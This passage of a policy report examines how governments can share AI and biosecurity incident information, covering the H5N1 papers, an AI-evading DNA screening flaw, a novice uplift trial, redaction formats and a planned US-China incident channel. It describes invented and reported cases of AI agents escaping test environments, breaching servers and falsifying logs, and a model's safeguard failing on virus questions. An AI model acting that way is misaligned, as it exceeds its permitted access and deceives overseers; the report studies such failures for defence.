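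The majority now thought the papers would not let anyone cause harm in the near term, because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They also thought the findings could help laboratories watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses, and they feared that other countries would see the United States as withholding health information and cooperate less. The six dissenters read the same revised manuscript and concluded that Fouchier's data were "immediately and directly enabling". They doubted that surveillance laboratories could make much use of the data soon.

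CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* quotes one dissenter, Michael Osterholm, complaining that the board had "just kicked the can down the road to the next manuscript". He had a point, because the board was still asking the government in April to build a controlled-access mechanism, after deciding it could do without one. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

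No misuse of the papers has become public since then, but this is weak evidence that publication was safe, since hardly anyone with the skills to misuse them has a motive. The dispute may have done some of the damage the board wanted to avoid. Six months of headlines publicized which experiments American security experts feared, and Lewis and colleagues warn that late attempts at secrecy often draw attention to the hazard. Governments that want to restrict a biological report therefore have to agree on who can receive it, and under what rules, before it is written.

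### A flaw in DNA screening

A more recent case went much better. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check customers' requests for similarity to known threats. Murphy, Wheeler and Horvitz call this step a choke point in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, because it is where a digital design becomes a physical object. AI protein design tools can in effect paraphrase a dangerous protein, producing a version the software may not recognise.

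Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann found the weakness while preparing for a workshop in October 2023. They sent redesigned sequences for a known toxin to four DNA companies, and nearly all passed the companies' screening, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper. At the workshop, the biosecurity lead of the White House's National Security Council held up their paper and told them they probably did not want to distribute it. *The Paraphrase Project*, a page on Horvitz's website, dates their first technical report to 27 October 2023.

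The researchers then worked privately with DNA suppliers, screening companies and biosecurity specialists on a repair. They published *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025) in *Science* on 2 October, about 23 months after the first report. The screening software had originally missed thousands of redesigned sequences. After the repair, it caught 97% of the most dangerous ones, according to Donlon, writing for the trade site GlobalSpec.

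*Science* agreed to publish without the riskiest data and code. A non-profit in Geneva, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), holds them and checks who is asking and why before it releases anything. The level of access depends on how hazardous the material is. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to keep the service running, which is sensible because there is no obvious date when the material will become safe to release.

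This is close to the mechanism that the American board wanted in 2012, but the conditions were easier. The flaw was in software, so somebody could fix it before publication. Most of the people who needed the details worked for a few companies, while the flu data mattered to health officials in dozens of countries. A private body held the files, so nobody had to choose between classifying them and leaving them open to a freedom of information request. The researchers also settled the arrangement before the public heard about the problem.

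Better software does not help if a supplier does not screen its orders or has not installed the update. The 97% also refers to computer predictions. The researchers deliberately did not make the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the missed designs would have worked. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* advises researchers to take as few steps as possible towards a real biological hazard, since proving that a threat works can create a new information hazard and may be a crime. Biological reports will therefore often be less certain than cyber reports, because an investigator can safely test a software flaw on a spare computer.

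### How much do models help?

The danger of a biological report also depends on what its readers could do with it, and AI models may be changing that. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of how much models help beginners in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had eight weeks to work through five tasks. Together the tasks imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence, but with a virus that does not cause disease.

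The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the ordinary web. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, so the models made no detectable difference to the main result. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

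Other results were more favourable to the models. Of the people with models, 68.8% succeeded at keeping cells alive, compared with 55.3% of the others, although chance could explain a gap of that size. People with models also got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that models multiply a beginner's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models might therefore have somewhat reduced that chance or more than doubled it.

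The range is wide because the tasks were harder than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants also had a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials they needed, and getting either would be a serious obstacle for an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial but had no authority over its design.

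The trial's models are now more than a year old, and no comparable trial of 2026 models is public, so outsiders depend mostly on developers' own judgements of newer models. In its risk reports, Anthropic separates the danger that a model helps people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons from the danger that it helps experts produce new ones. Anthropic switched on stricter safeguards against the first danger as a precaution when it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025. That July, OpenAI began to treat some of its models as having "High" capability in biology, also as a precaution.

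In 2026 it also became uncertain whether AI models could meaningfully help experts. In its June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for new weapons. In September Anthropic said that its 2025 models had clearly been too weak to give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous research, but that it could no longer say this of its current models. Anthropic is judging its own products, and outsiders cannot check most of the evidence.

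Hong's trial provides little evidence about this second danger, because it tested beginners, while the people in Anthropic's five cases were working scientists. The help those scientists received varied. In a case involving bird flu, the classifiers had restricted a researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, which provided mainly clerical help with planning and data. In another, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application for research on the virus family that includes smallpox. Writing such an application requires expert knowledge, although it is far from making a weapon.

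The reports that sound most alarming are therefore the least informative to governments. A beginner who asks a chatbot for help building a weapon leaves an obvious record but probably cannot build it. A skilled scientist could do far more, and his requests look like ordinary research. A foreign government would need to know his institution, funding and previous work to judge the risk, details that Anthropic withheld from the public.

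### What states already declare

The yearly declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention are one place to check whether a military laboratory's research is openly acknowledged. The Convention has no inspectors. In 1986 its members agreed instead to exchange information, to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions" (the decision is quoted in CBW Events, which reports on the Convention's meetings). The declarations cover high-security laboratories, biological defence programmes, unusual outbreaks, relevant laws and vaccine factories.

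A little over 100 of the Convention's nearly 190 members have filed declarations in recent years, and the number has risen for about a decade. The United States and Russia file, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says China has filed every year since 1989. The UN disarmament office (UNODA)'s page *CBM statistics* (2024) links to a country's declaration only if that country agrees to make it public.

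Many of the states that do not file declarations are small, have no high-security laboratories and would have to collect information from several ministries to report almost nothing. They face no penalty for not filing. CBW Events suggests that some are also put off because it is unclear what the declarations achieve. Shearer, Potter and colleagues add in *Increasing BWC Assurance through Transparency & Information Sharing* that observers doubt whether the declarations are complete and accurate, and that hardly anyone analyses them.

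Filing a declaration is also poor evidence of honesty. The Soviet Union took part from the first exchange in 1987 while it was running the world's largest secret biological weapons programme. Most of its scientists thought they were doing basic or defensive research, according to a former deputy head whom Anthropic cites, so an official can sign a false declaration without knowing it.

The declarations are too slow to serve as incident reports. They are due each 15 April and cover the previous calendar year, according to UNODA's *How to submit*, so information about an event in January 2026 is due in April 2027. The forms also have no section for an AI model's conversations or test results. A working group has been discussing stronger transparency and verification measures, and CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes the agenda for its August 2026 meeting.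 The group's mandate includes possible legally binding measures, but a yearly form would not provide early warning even if it were binding.

### What silence costs

The argument for secrecy is strong, since nobody can take back a leaked biological finding and the worst outcome is a pandemic. But an outbreak can also start without a leak, and a health authority that was not told about the threat will be less prepared for it.

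Suppose that informed health authorities could prevent a share *s* of the deaths in an outbreak, by stocking the right drugs or recognising the disease sooner. Suppose also that informing them raises the chance of an outbreak by a proportion *r*, because the report might leak to an attacker. Expected deaths are then (1 + *r*)(1 − *s*) times what they would be under secrecy, so sharing saves lives if

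r < s / (1 − s)

If preparation could prevent 20% of the deaths, sharing is worthwhile as long as it raises the chance of an outbreak by less than a quarter. If it could prevent only 5%, the limit is about 5%. The number of people who might die does not appear in the formula, because a larger outbreak makes both the leak and the lack of preparation worse. "It could kill millions" is therefore not enough by itself to justify secrecy. (The formula does assume that a leak would lead to the same kind of outbreak that might have happened anyway. If it would allow a worse one, the case for secrecy is stronger.)

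H5N1 was already circulating in birds, so an outbreak could start naturally and a leak would add relatively little to the danger. This favours sharing, and it fits the majority's argument in 2012. For a new pathogen that does not exist in nature, however, the chance of an outbreak is close to zero while nobody knows how to make it, and a leak could multiply that chance many times over. A capability finding about such a pathogen should go to very few people, even among allies.

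Health authorities have also suffered from too much secrecy. In 2013 researchers announced a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not seem to stop. With the journal's agreement, they withheld its genetic sequence until a treatment existed. But Lewis and colleagues point out that this severely limited how many laboratories could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually obtained the bacteria, they found that an existing antitoxin worked. Officials had worried about an untreatable poison for longer than necessary because too few people could check the claim.

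An earlier decision favoured publication. In 2001 Australian researchers trying to control mouse populations accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed vaccinated mice. Critics feared that someone might do the same to smallpox. The Australian government considered publication safer, partly because another laboratory might otherwise repeat the accident without realising the danger. Some experts later credited the paper with encouraging work on smallpox drugs, because it showed that a vaccine alone might not be enough.

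These benefits depend on having people who can use the information. If nobody can act on a warning, sharing it risks a leak without preventing any deaths. The six dissenters in 2012 doubted that flu surveillance was good enough to benefit from Fouchier's data. SFist reports that by April 2026 the Trump administration had cut some funding for biological defence and left important federal posts in the field empty.

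## Can a report teach the lesson without the dangerous detail?

A report can usually teach its main lesson without the dangerous detail, because different readers need different parts of it. A server's owner needs to know which software to fix, while another developer may only need to know that a test environment had a way out. But every method of separating these parts has a weakness, and a report that reveals too little is hard to act on or check.

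### A form with five fields

An op-ed in Eurasia Review proposes a short record that countries could exchange even if their AI laws differ. The table condenses this record to five fields and compares them with the form that Perset and colleagues wrote for the OECD.

| Field | What goes in it | Closest match among the OECD's 29 fields |
|---|---|---|
| Task | What someone asked the agent to do, and with which tools | The system's general type of task and its autonomy (both optional) |
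| Boundary crossed | What the agent did beyond its task | None, apart from the free-text description |
| Evidence | Logs, access records and accounts from the people affected | Supporting material (mandatory) |
| Containment | How someone noticed and stopped the agent, and when testing resumed | Actions taken (optional) |
| Effect | Any harm to outsiders | Severity and type of harm (mandatory) |

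The OECD form has no field for the boundary, which is the central fact in a control incident. It would have to go into the free-text description, where two countries could word the same failure so differently that nobody notices the match. The options for the system's task are broad types such as forecasting or content generation, so they don't record the agent's specific instructions. Perset and colleagues drew their fields from four existing frameworks, including a portal for product recalls, which may explain why failures in private tests fit them badly.

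The OECD form also has an optional field for "steps to reproduce the incident". Both a developer looking for the cause and an attacker would want those steps more than anything else in the report. None of the 29 fields records who may read the others, and the OECD plans to accept reports through its public incidents monitor. Perset and colleagues let others adapt the form, so a confidential version could move the risky field to a separate page.

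The op-ed also proposes that reports separate what observers saw from guesses about what the agent intended, and that they not accept an agent's own explanation in place of logs. This would make reports easier to compare. Participants in NIST's May workshop also wanted comparable reports and called for common reporting formats, according to ExecutiveGov.

A form only sorts the information. Under "boundary crossed", an entry like "entered a company's server" is too vague to help anyone, but an exact entry may itself be the sensitive detail, so the sender still has to decide who can read it.

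### Different versions for different readers

The safest way to produce several versions is to write the full report once and shorten it in steps, so that each version contains everything in the shorter ones. Shortening the full report separately for each version is riskier. If one version names only the software and another only the country, anyone who obtains both has both facts.

Labels tell each reader how far a version may travel. The best-known set is the Traffic Light Protocol, which FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, publishes. CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022) explains the five labels:

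- *RED*: only the individual recipients may see the information.
- *AMBER+STRICT*: recipients may share it inside their own organisation with people who need it.
- *AMBER*: they may also share it with their organisation's clients who need it.
- *GREEN*: they may share it within their community, but not publicly.
- *CLEAR*: anyone may see it.

Each passage can have its own label, so one report can combine a remedy marked GREEN with a description of the flaw marked RED. AMBER removes some of the delay that originator control causes. A national cybersecurity team's "clients" include the organisations it serves, so a Japanese team with an AMBER warning could alert Japanese firms at risk without asking Washington. AMBER+STRICT does not allow this, but CISA notes that recipients may still use the information to protect outsiders if they keep the document to themselves. For example, the Japanese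 team could tell a hospital to block certain connections without explaining why.

The labels have no legal force and do not override freedom of information laws. They can also mean different things in different countries. CISA counts only organisations that have a legal agreement with it as clients, so an AMBER warning might be shared less widely in the United States than in Japan. CISA's guide also lets a government agency pass an AMBER report to national security partners that need it, so the label does not keep the report from intelligence agencies. The default audience for GREEN is the cybersecurity community, which would be wrong for a report about a biological virus. Senders can avoid some of these problems by specifying exactly who may see a report.

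### Waiting, and leaving out names

A sender can also hold back details until they are less dangerous. Whether release is the default matters more than the date chosen. If details stay secret until an official approves their release, many will probably stay secret for good, because approval brings the official some risk and little benefit. If they come out on a set date unless an official objects in writing, somebody has to keep justifying the secrecy. Release by default suits most cyber reports but would be reckless for biological ones.

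Leaving out names works well for NASA because thousands of pilots could have written any given report, but only a few companies train the most capable AI models. At least four developers used Irregular's test environment in 2026, so a report that mentions the environment but omits the developer leaves readers with a short list of candidates. The date or the type of victim could reduce that list to one. Removing the name therefore hides the developer mainly from casual readers, and a developer that fears a fine would gain more from a legal safe harbour than from anonymity.

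### A pool for many governments

A neutral body can collect reports from many governments and pass on only what each of them agrees to share. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and discusses whether a regulator should run an AI incident reporting system. Senator Edward Markey's Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act, introduced in September, would create a five-member American body with no power to regulate.

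The IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database is a working model for sharing between governments. Since 1995 it has covered nuclear and other radioactive material that has gone missing or turned up where it should not be, including through theft and smuggling. Under the IAEA's *Guidelines for the ITDB States' Points of Contact* (2023), each participating state appoints an official who files reports in two parts. Part 1 gives the date, place and type of incident, the material involved and whether anyone recovered it, and Part 2 describes what happened.

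Participating states normally see both parts, but the reporting state can withhold Part 2. International organisations see only Part 1, and the public gets yearly totals. Reports leave out personal information about suspects and others involved, and states should not publish each other's data without consent. Each state can give access to at most five people.

Several features of the reporting system would suit AI incidents. States can report failed attempts as well as completed ones, use a simpler quarterly form for frequent minor events, and classify an incident as of "undetermined intent". A similar category would let a government report an AI agent in its network before it knows whether anyone sent it there.

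Participation has been patchy, however. NucNet, a nuclear news agency, reports that only 34 of the 145 participating states reported incidents in 2025. The figures do not show whether the other 111 had no incidents or chose not to report them. The 34 states reported 236 incidents, up from 147 in 2024, but the IAEA attributed the rise to late reports. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) gives a total of 4,626 incidents for 1993 to 2025, or about 140 a year.

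The database is also slow. States should report within 24 hours if they can, but the IAEA admits that they rarely do. It runs a separate round-the-clock website for emergencies, and a shared pool of AI incident reports would also need a separate channel for early warnings. The participants did not agree on a working definition of trafficking until 2015, 20 years after the database began. Governments should therefore probably start pooling AI reports before they have a perfect definition of an incident.

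The two-part form would give less protection for AI incidents than for thefts of radioactive material. Someone who reads that thieves took a radioactive source from a lorry learns little that would help him take another, but Part 1 of an AI report might name the software involved, which is sensitive until a fix exists.

### A test in place of the story

Sometimes the sender can share a test instead of an account of the incident. Suppose an agent left its test environment through a connection that the operators thought they had closed. The developer could send others a small program that tries the same kind of connection from inside their own environments. The recipients could run it to find out whether they have the same problem, without learning whose agent escaped or what it did next.

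According to Infosecurity Magazine, SAFE, the exchange proposed by NVIDIA's alliance, could publish such tests along with detection rules and reference configurations (settings that other organisations can copy). These work best for containment failures, where a connection is either open or closed. Jacob Krell's objection that agent failures often have "no signature to match" applies to detection rules as much as to patches, and tests can miss rare failures. If an agent misbehaves in one run in 100, a recipient has a 37% chance of missing the behaviour in 100 test runs and would need 299 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it.

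A test can also be as dangerous as the account it replaces. A set of questions that reliably gets past a biological safeguard would help attackers, and a detection rule can show intruders what to avoid. Cryptography can sometimes hide the content of a test from the people who run it. SecureDNA, a non-profit screening service, compares encrypted DNA orders with an encrypted list of hazards, so suppliers do not see the list and SecureDNA does not see the orders. A customer could still place many orders to learn which ones get through, so suppliers also need to check who their customers are.

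### Proof that a record existed

A developer can prove that an incident record existed on a certain date without showing it to anyone. The developer runs the file through a hash function, which produces a short string of characters, or fingerprint, and publishes the fingerprint that day. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to reconstruct the file from its fingerprint. If an inspector is later allowed to read the record, the inspector computes its fingerprint again and compares it with the published one.

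Short entries need extra protection. If a field contains only a country's name, a reader can compute the fingerprints of all 200 or so country names and see which one matches. The sender prevents this by adding a long random number to the entry before fingerprinting it, and reveals the number only to people allowed to read the entry.

The sender can also fingerprint the five fields separately and combine the results into a single published fingerprint. An ally might then receive all five fields, while a rival receives two fields and the fingerprints of the other three. Both could check what they received against the published fingerprint, so the sender could not give them different accounts of the same field without one of them noticing.

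Fingerprinting a record does not prove that it is true. A developer could invent an entry, or publish fingerprints of two contradictory records and later reveal whichever suits it better. An agent can also falsify a log before anyone fingerprints it, as the agents in the Hugging Face break-in reportedly tried to do. Sending fingerprints to an outside system every few minutes would limit later tampering, but it would not catch entries that were false from the start.

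### A clearinghouse for capability findings

Findings about dangerous AI capabilities need their own reporting route, because there may be no victim to warn. O'Brien and colleagues interviewed 66 experts and proposed such a route in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024). A "finder", such as a developer or an independent tester, reports a dangerous capability to a coordinator, preferably inside the US government. The coordinator sorts the reports and passes the important ones to "defenders", who may be government agencies, other AI companies or DNA suppliers. The defenders get as much time as possible to prepare before the public hears about the capability.

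In one invented cyber example, a developer discovers during training that a model can find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The coordinator tells CISA, which checks the result. The developer improves its security, then works with agencies to find and repair weaknesses using the same model. A year later, a hostile country builds a similar model, but its attacks achieve little.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that keeping a dangerous capability secret works only if hostile actors do not already know about it or do not have access to a model that has it. Secrecy therefore matters less once anyone can download such a model.

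O'Brien and colleagues suggest sorting capabilities by the response they require, as CISA does for software flaws with categories such as "Track", "Attend" and "Act". A recipient could learn from one word that it has to respond at once, without learning what the model can do. But the categories would need agreed meanings. They warn that one person may take "high" danger to mean about ten expected deaths and another at least 1,000.

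When O'Brien and colleagues made their proposal, an executive order by President Biden already required developers to report some test results. O'Brien and colleagues doubted the order's legal basis because the government had previously used the same power only for limited surveys of the defence industry. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, seven months after the proposal came out, and Congress is not known to have created the coordinator.

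Parts of the idea exist separately. Frontier Model Forum members share capability findings with each other. Gold Eagle uses frontier models to find flaws, much as in the cyber example, but it handles software flaws, not findings about what models can do. The process that Emil Michael is designing could include such findings, though nothing public indicates it will.

The proposal also focused mainly on the United States. O'Brien and colleagues left other countries' systems to later research. They treated foreign governments as possible recipients of information, for example through the Five Eyes intelligence partnership, so allies would still depend on the United States deciding to share.

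### An invented cyber incident

Suppose an American developer tests an AI agent in a mock-up of a freight company. The agent gets out of the mock-up and enters a real freight company's server through a previously unknown flaw in file-transfer software. The developer discovers the breach on day 1. The software's maker releases a fix on day 20, and by day 180 most owners have installed it.

| Field | Full entry | Sensitive detail |
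|---|---|---|
| Task | Match delivery records inside the mock-up, using a web browser and a coding tool | Little |
| Boundary crossed | Left the mock-up and entered a real server through a flaw | The flaw and, before the fix, the software's name |
| Evidence | The agent's log, the server's log and the freight company's confirmation | Personal data and how the developer monitors its agents |
| Containment | Agent stopped on day 1; testing resumed on day 12, after new controls passed a repeat of the test | Any gap that remains in the controls |
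| Effect | Agent copied 4,000 customers' contact details; no known further use | The victim's name |

The versions below assume that Japan is the ally and China is the rival.

| Recipient | Day 1 | Day 30 | Day 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | The software's name and traces to look for (AMBER+STRICT) | The fix, the traces and how the agent got out (AMBER) | The full report without personal data or instructions for an attack |
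| Rival | Nothing, unless the agent entered its systems | The public advice, with a recommendation on closing test environments | The public lesson report, which it can check against the published fingerprint |
| Companies | The flaw for the software's maker; what the agent copied for the victim | The fix and the traces for everyone who uses the software | A containment test for other developers |
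| Public | Nothing | The software's name, the fix and the fact that an AI agent used the flaw | A lesson report without the victim's name, unless the victim agrees |

The hardest decision is whether to give Japan the software's name on the first day. A leak could help attackers, although they may find the flaw anyway. Japan's cyber agency could use the name and the traces to search government networks for intruders. Marking the document AMBER+STRICT keeps it inside the agency while still letting the agency protect others. If the software were rare in Japan, it would be better to wait for the fix before sharing the name.

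China gets nothing on day 1 because it could exploit the flaw before anyone repairs it. After the fix, withholding the advice from China would achieve little, since the advice is public and Chinese companies may run the same software. The recommendation on test environments reveals almost nothing about the model, and it could prevent a Chinese agent from escaping the same way. But if the agent had entered a Chinese system, the United States should tell China on day 1, because early notice makes it easier for China to believe that nobody sent the agent.

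The public has to wait because most people can do nothing until there is a fix. The freight company's customers are an exception, since their details are in the agent's records, and the company may have a legal duty to tell them sooner.

### An invented biological incident

Now suppose a scientist gets a model to answer questions about an animal virus, even though a safeguard should have stopped it from answering. The scientist works at an institute in a country allied with neither side. The developer discovers this in a routine review on day 1 and repairs the safeguard on day 9. Nobody knows whether the scientist meant any harm.

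| Field | Full entry | Sensitive detail |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Answer general questions about biology | Little |
| Boundary crossed | The safeguard failed on questions about one virus | The virus and the wording that got through |
| Evidence | Conversation records and an assessment by two outside experts | Almost everything |
| Containment | Account closed; safeguard repaired and tested | The questions in the test |
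| Effect | No known laboratory work; intent undetermined | The scientist's identity |

| Recipient | Day 1 | Day 30 | Day 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | A warning to a few officials, with any links to their country (RED) | The experts' overall judgement; the virus's name only for officials who can prepare for it (RED) | The result of any investigation, but no further technical detail |
| Rival | Nothing, unless the danger is imminent and it can stop it | Nothing | A yearly count of similar cases |
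| Companies | Account details for other developers, where the law allows | A test that uses harmless questions | An updated test |
| Public | Nothing | Nothing | The fact that a safeguard failed and that the developer repaired it |

Six months later, this report is barely more open than on day 30, because the repaired safeguard protects only one company's model and the answers remain useful to anyone who has them. Naming the virus could also draw the attention of people who might misuse it.

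Other developers get the warning on day 1 because a blocked user can move to a competitor within days, as happened in Anthropic's chikungunya case. They need enough information to recognise the account, but they don't need to see the conversation. Their lawyers will have to check whether privacy law allows this sharing. Whoever reads the warning should remember that the scientist may be working on a vaccine.

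An ally's health ministry needs the virus's name only if it can use it, for example to buy a drug or prepare a laboratory test. The rival gets a count because that shows that safeguards sometimes fail but doesn't reveal a weakness. The decision would be harder if the scientist worked in the rival's country, because the police there might be the only ones who could stop an attack but might also be protecting a state programme.

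### What readers lose and what they can rebuild

A report stripped of dangerous detail can be too vague to use. Suppose a hospital runs 300 software products and officials warn it only that an AI agent broke in through "widely used software". The hospital would have to check all 300 to be sure, so it would probably check none. The warning may even do harm if officials then assume that the hospital knows about the problem.

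Vagueness also makes a report hard to check. A fingerprint would show that the developer had not changed the record since day 1, but only someone allowed to read the evidence can judge whether it is convincing. Governments could let a trusted third party read the full record and confirm that the short version is fair. Agreeing on a third party takes time, so they would have to choose one before an incident.

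A skilled reader may be able to work out what the sender removed. As an invented example, suppose a report on the freight company mentions file-transfer software, 15 products fit that description, and an AI-assisted search for flaws costs $5,000 per product. An attacker could search all 15 for $75,000, or just one for $5,000 if the report named it. Leaving out the name would deter a small-time criminal but hardly slow down a spy service.

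Before releasing a report, the sender can test whether it has removed the right details. It can give the redacted version to a specialist who does not know the case and see how much the specialist can recover in a day with a frontier model. If the specialist finds the flaw, the sender has to cut more or wait. If the specialist can't work out what a defender should do, the sender has cut too much. For biological reports, the specialist should stop well before recovering a method, since success would create the hazard the test is meant to prevent.

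### When to send only the remedy

A government should share only the remedy, without an account of what happened, if two conditions hold. First, recipients must be able to apply the remedy and check that it worked without knowing what went wrong. Second, the harm the account would do if it leaked must outweigh the good it would do by persuading more recipients to act.

For example, suppose the remedy alone would persuade 12 of 20 countries to act, the full account would persuade 16, and each country that acts avoids one break-in. Sending the full account then prevents four more break-ins. If each country has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is again 18%. If a leak would cause 50 break-ins, the expected number is about nine, so the sender should hold back the account. Once most owners have installed the fix and a leak would cause only ten, the expected number falls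 to about two, and the account is worth sending.

Under this rule, governments can share advice on closing a test environment without the incident details at almost any time, even with a rival. With a software fix, they often have to include the traces of the attack as well, because system owners need them to look for intruders. After a biological incident, most recipients may only ever receive the remedy.

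## How would the incident channel between the United States and China work?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Ten weeks later, neither had published how it would work. If the AI agent in the hypothetical freight company case had entered a Chinese system, for example, the United States would have had good reason to tell China on the first day.

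### One sentence in two texts

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, proposed the channel to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, three days before President Xi Jinping began a state visit. He described a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to Associated Press' *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026). Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) adds that the proposal left out export controls on chips and that the Chinese government had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal.

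The United States and China had agreed to establish an AI communication channel by the end of the visit on 25 September. Each government then published a list of results. The table compares the American wording, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), with the Chinese wording in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

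| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Their purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

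Each text describes the channel in one sentence. The two sentences are so similar that officials probably negotiated the wording together, except for the name of the technology.

The White House also announced that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", which President Trump prefers because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. The Chinese list does not include this agreement. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry, when asked about the term, said it "respects the US side's wording", which does not commit China to using it.

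The difference in terms is probably harmless, because American officials use "SI" for AI in general. But many researchers use "superintelligence" only for systems far more capable than people. A lawyer who read the American text that way could argue that the channel does not cover an ordinary AI agent that acts outside its instructions. A shared definition of an incident would prevent this, whichever term each side uses.

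The talks are also part of the trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* cites China's commerce ministry as saying that Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who lead the two countries' trade teams, also lead the AI dialogue and have already held its first session. This arrangement helped the channel start quickly because the two teams meet often. It also puts economic officials in charge of a subject that mostly concerns cybersecurity agencies, although the US Treasury has some experience from managing Gold Eagle.

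### From Shenzhen to Miami

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release. He also warned against "illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that he wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly of serious incidents involving its own models.

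Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the governments had agreed "in principle to explore" a notification mechanism, but that its scope and operation remained unclear. That sounds weaker than September's agreement to establish one, although the wording is the newspaper's. It is also unclear whether the AI dialogue's promised November session took place.

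The most prominent AI result of the meeting concerned weapons. Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (Rediff, 2026). Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that China's more general published account called for human control of AI but mentioned no limits on military systems. It adds that Xi and President Biden had agreed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

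Neither government has explained how anyone would check the military understanding, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Washington also announced more about it than Beijing confirmed, as with the term "super intelligence". The same could happen with the incident channel if the two governments described its rules in separate statements, and they might not discover the disagreement until someone needed the channel.

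Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Trump administration announced new restrictions to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American AI chips through data centres in other countries. China threatened countermeasures the next day. Neither side is known to have withdrawn from the channel over this, which suggests that leaving chips out of the proposal has worked so far. But the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and if the trade talks break down, the AI dialogue could stop too, because the same two officials run both.

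The chip dispute could also discourage honest reports. Suppose a Chinese developer's agent strays from its instructions while running on restricted American chips in a rented data centre. A full report could reveal where the agent ran, and American officials could use that information to close the data centre to Chinese customers. Washington could promise not to use incident reports to enforce export controls, but the promise would be hard to defend in Congress.

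On 30 November the US government warned American companies that doing business in China carried growing risks, including prosecution and bans on leaving the country. Mediafax's *Confiscări de active, urmăriri penale și interdicții de călătorie*, relaying a Reuters report, notes that the Treasury, which leads the AI talks, did not join the three bodies that issued the warning. Trump has nevertheless said that Xi will attend the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). As of 4 December, neither side had published a summit agenda item that would settle the channel's rules.

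### What the governments have not made public

| Question | Public so far | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an incident? | Bessent speaks of "serious" incidents that involve a country's own models | A definition, and whether it covers near misses and misuse |
| When is a message due? | It should be prompt | The threshold and the deadline |
| Who is at each end? | Bessent and He lead the wider talks | The office that sends, the office that answers and their hours |
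| What does a message contain? | Nothing | The required facts, the language and who else may read it |
| What must the receiver do? | Nothing | Whether it has to confirm receipt, reply or warn anyone |

The governments may have settled some of this in private, or they may have settled very little. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out the day after the summit that the threshold for notifications and their content were unclear. The Shenzhen meeting did not visibly change that.

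Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that a key measure of success was whether the leaders' earlier agreements became working arrangements. Rivals have faced each of these questions before, and their answers are a useful starting point.

### What should trigger a message

Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that one likely trigger was an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

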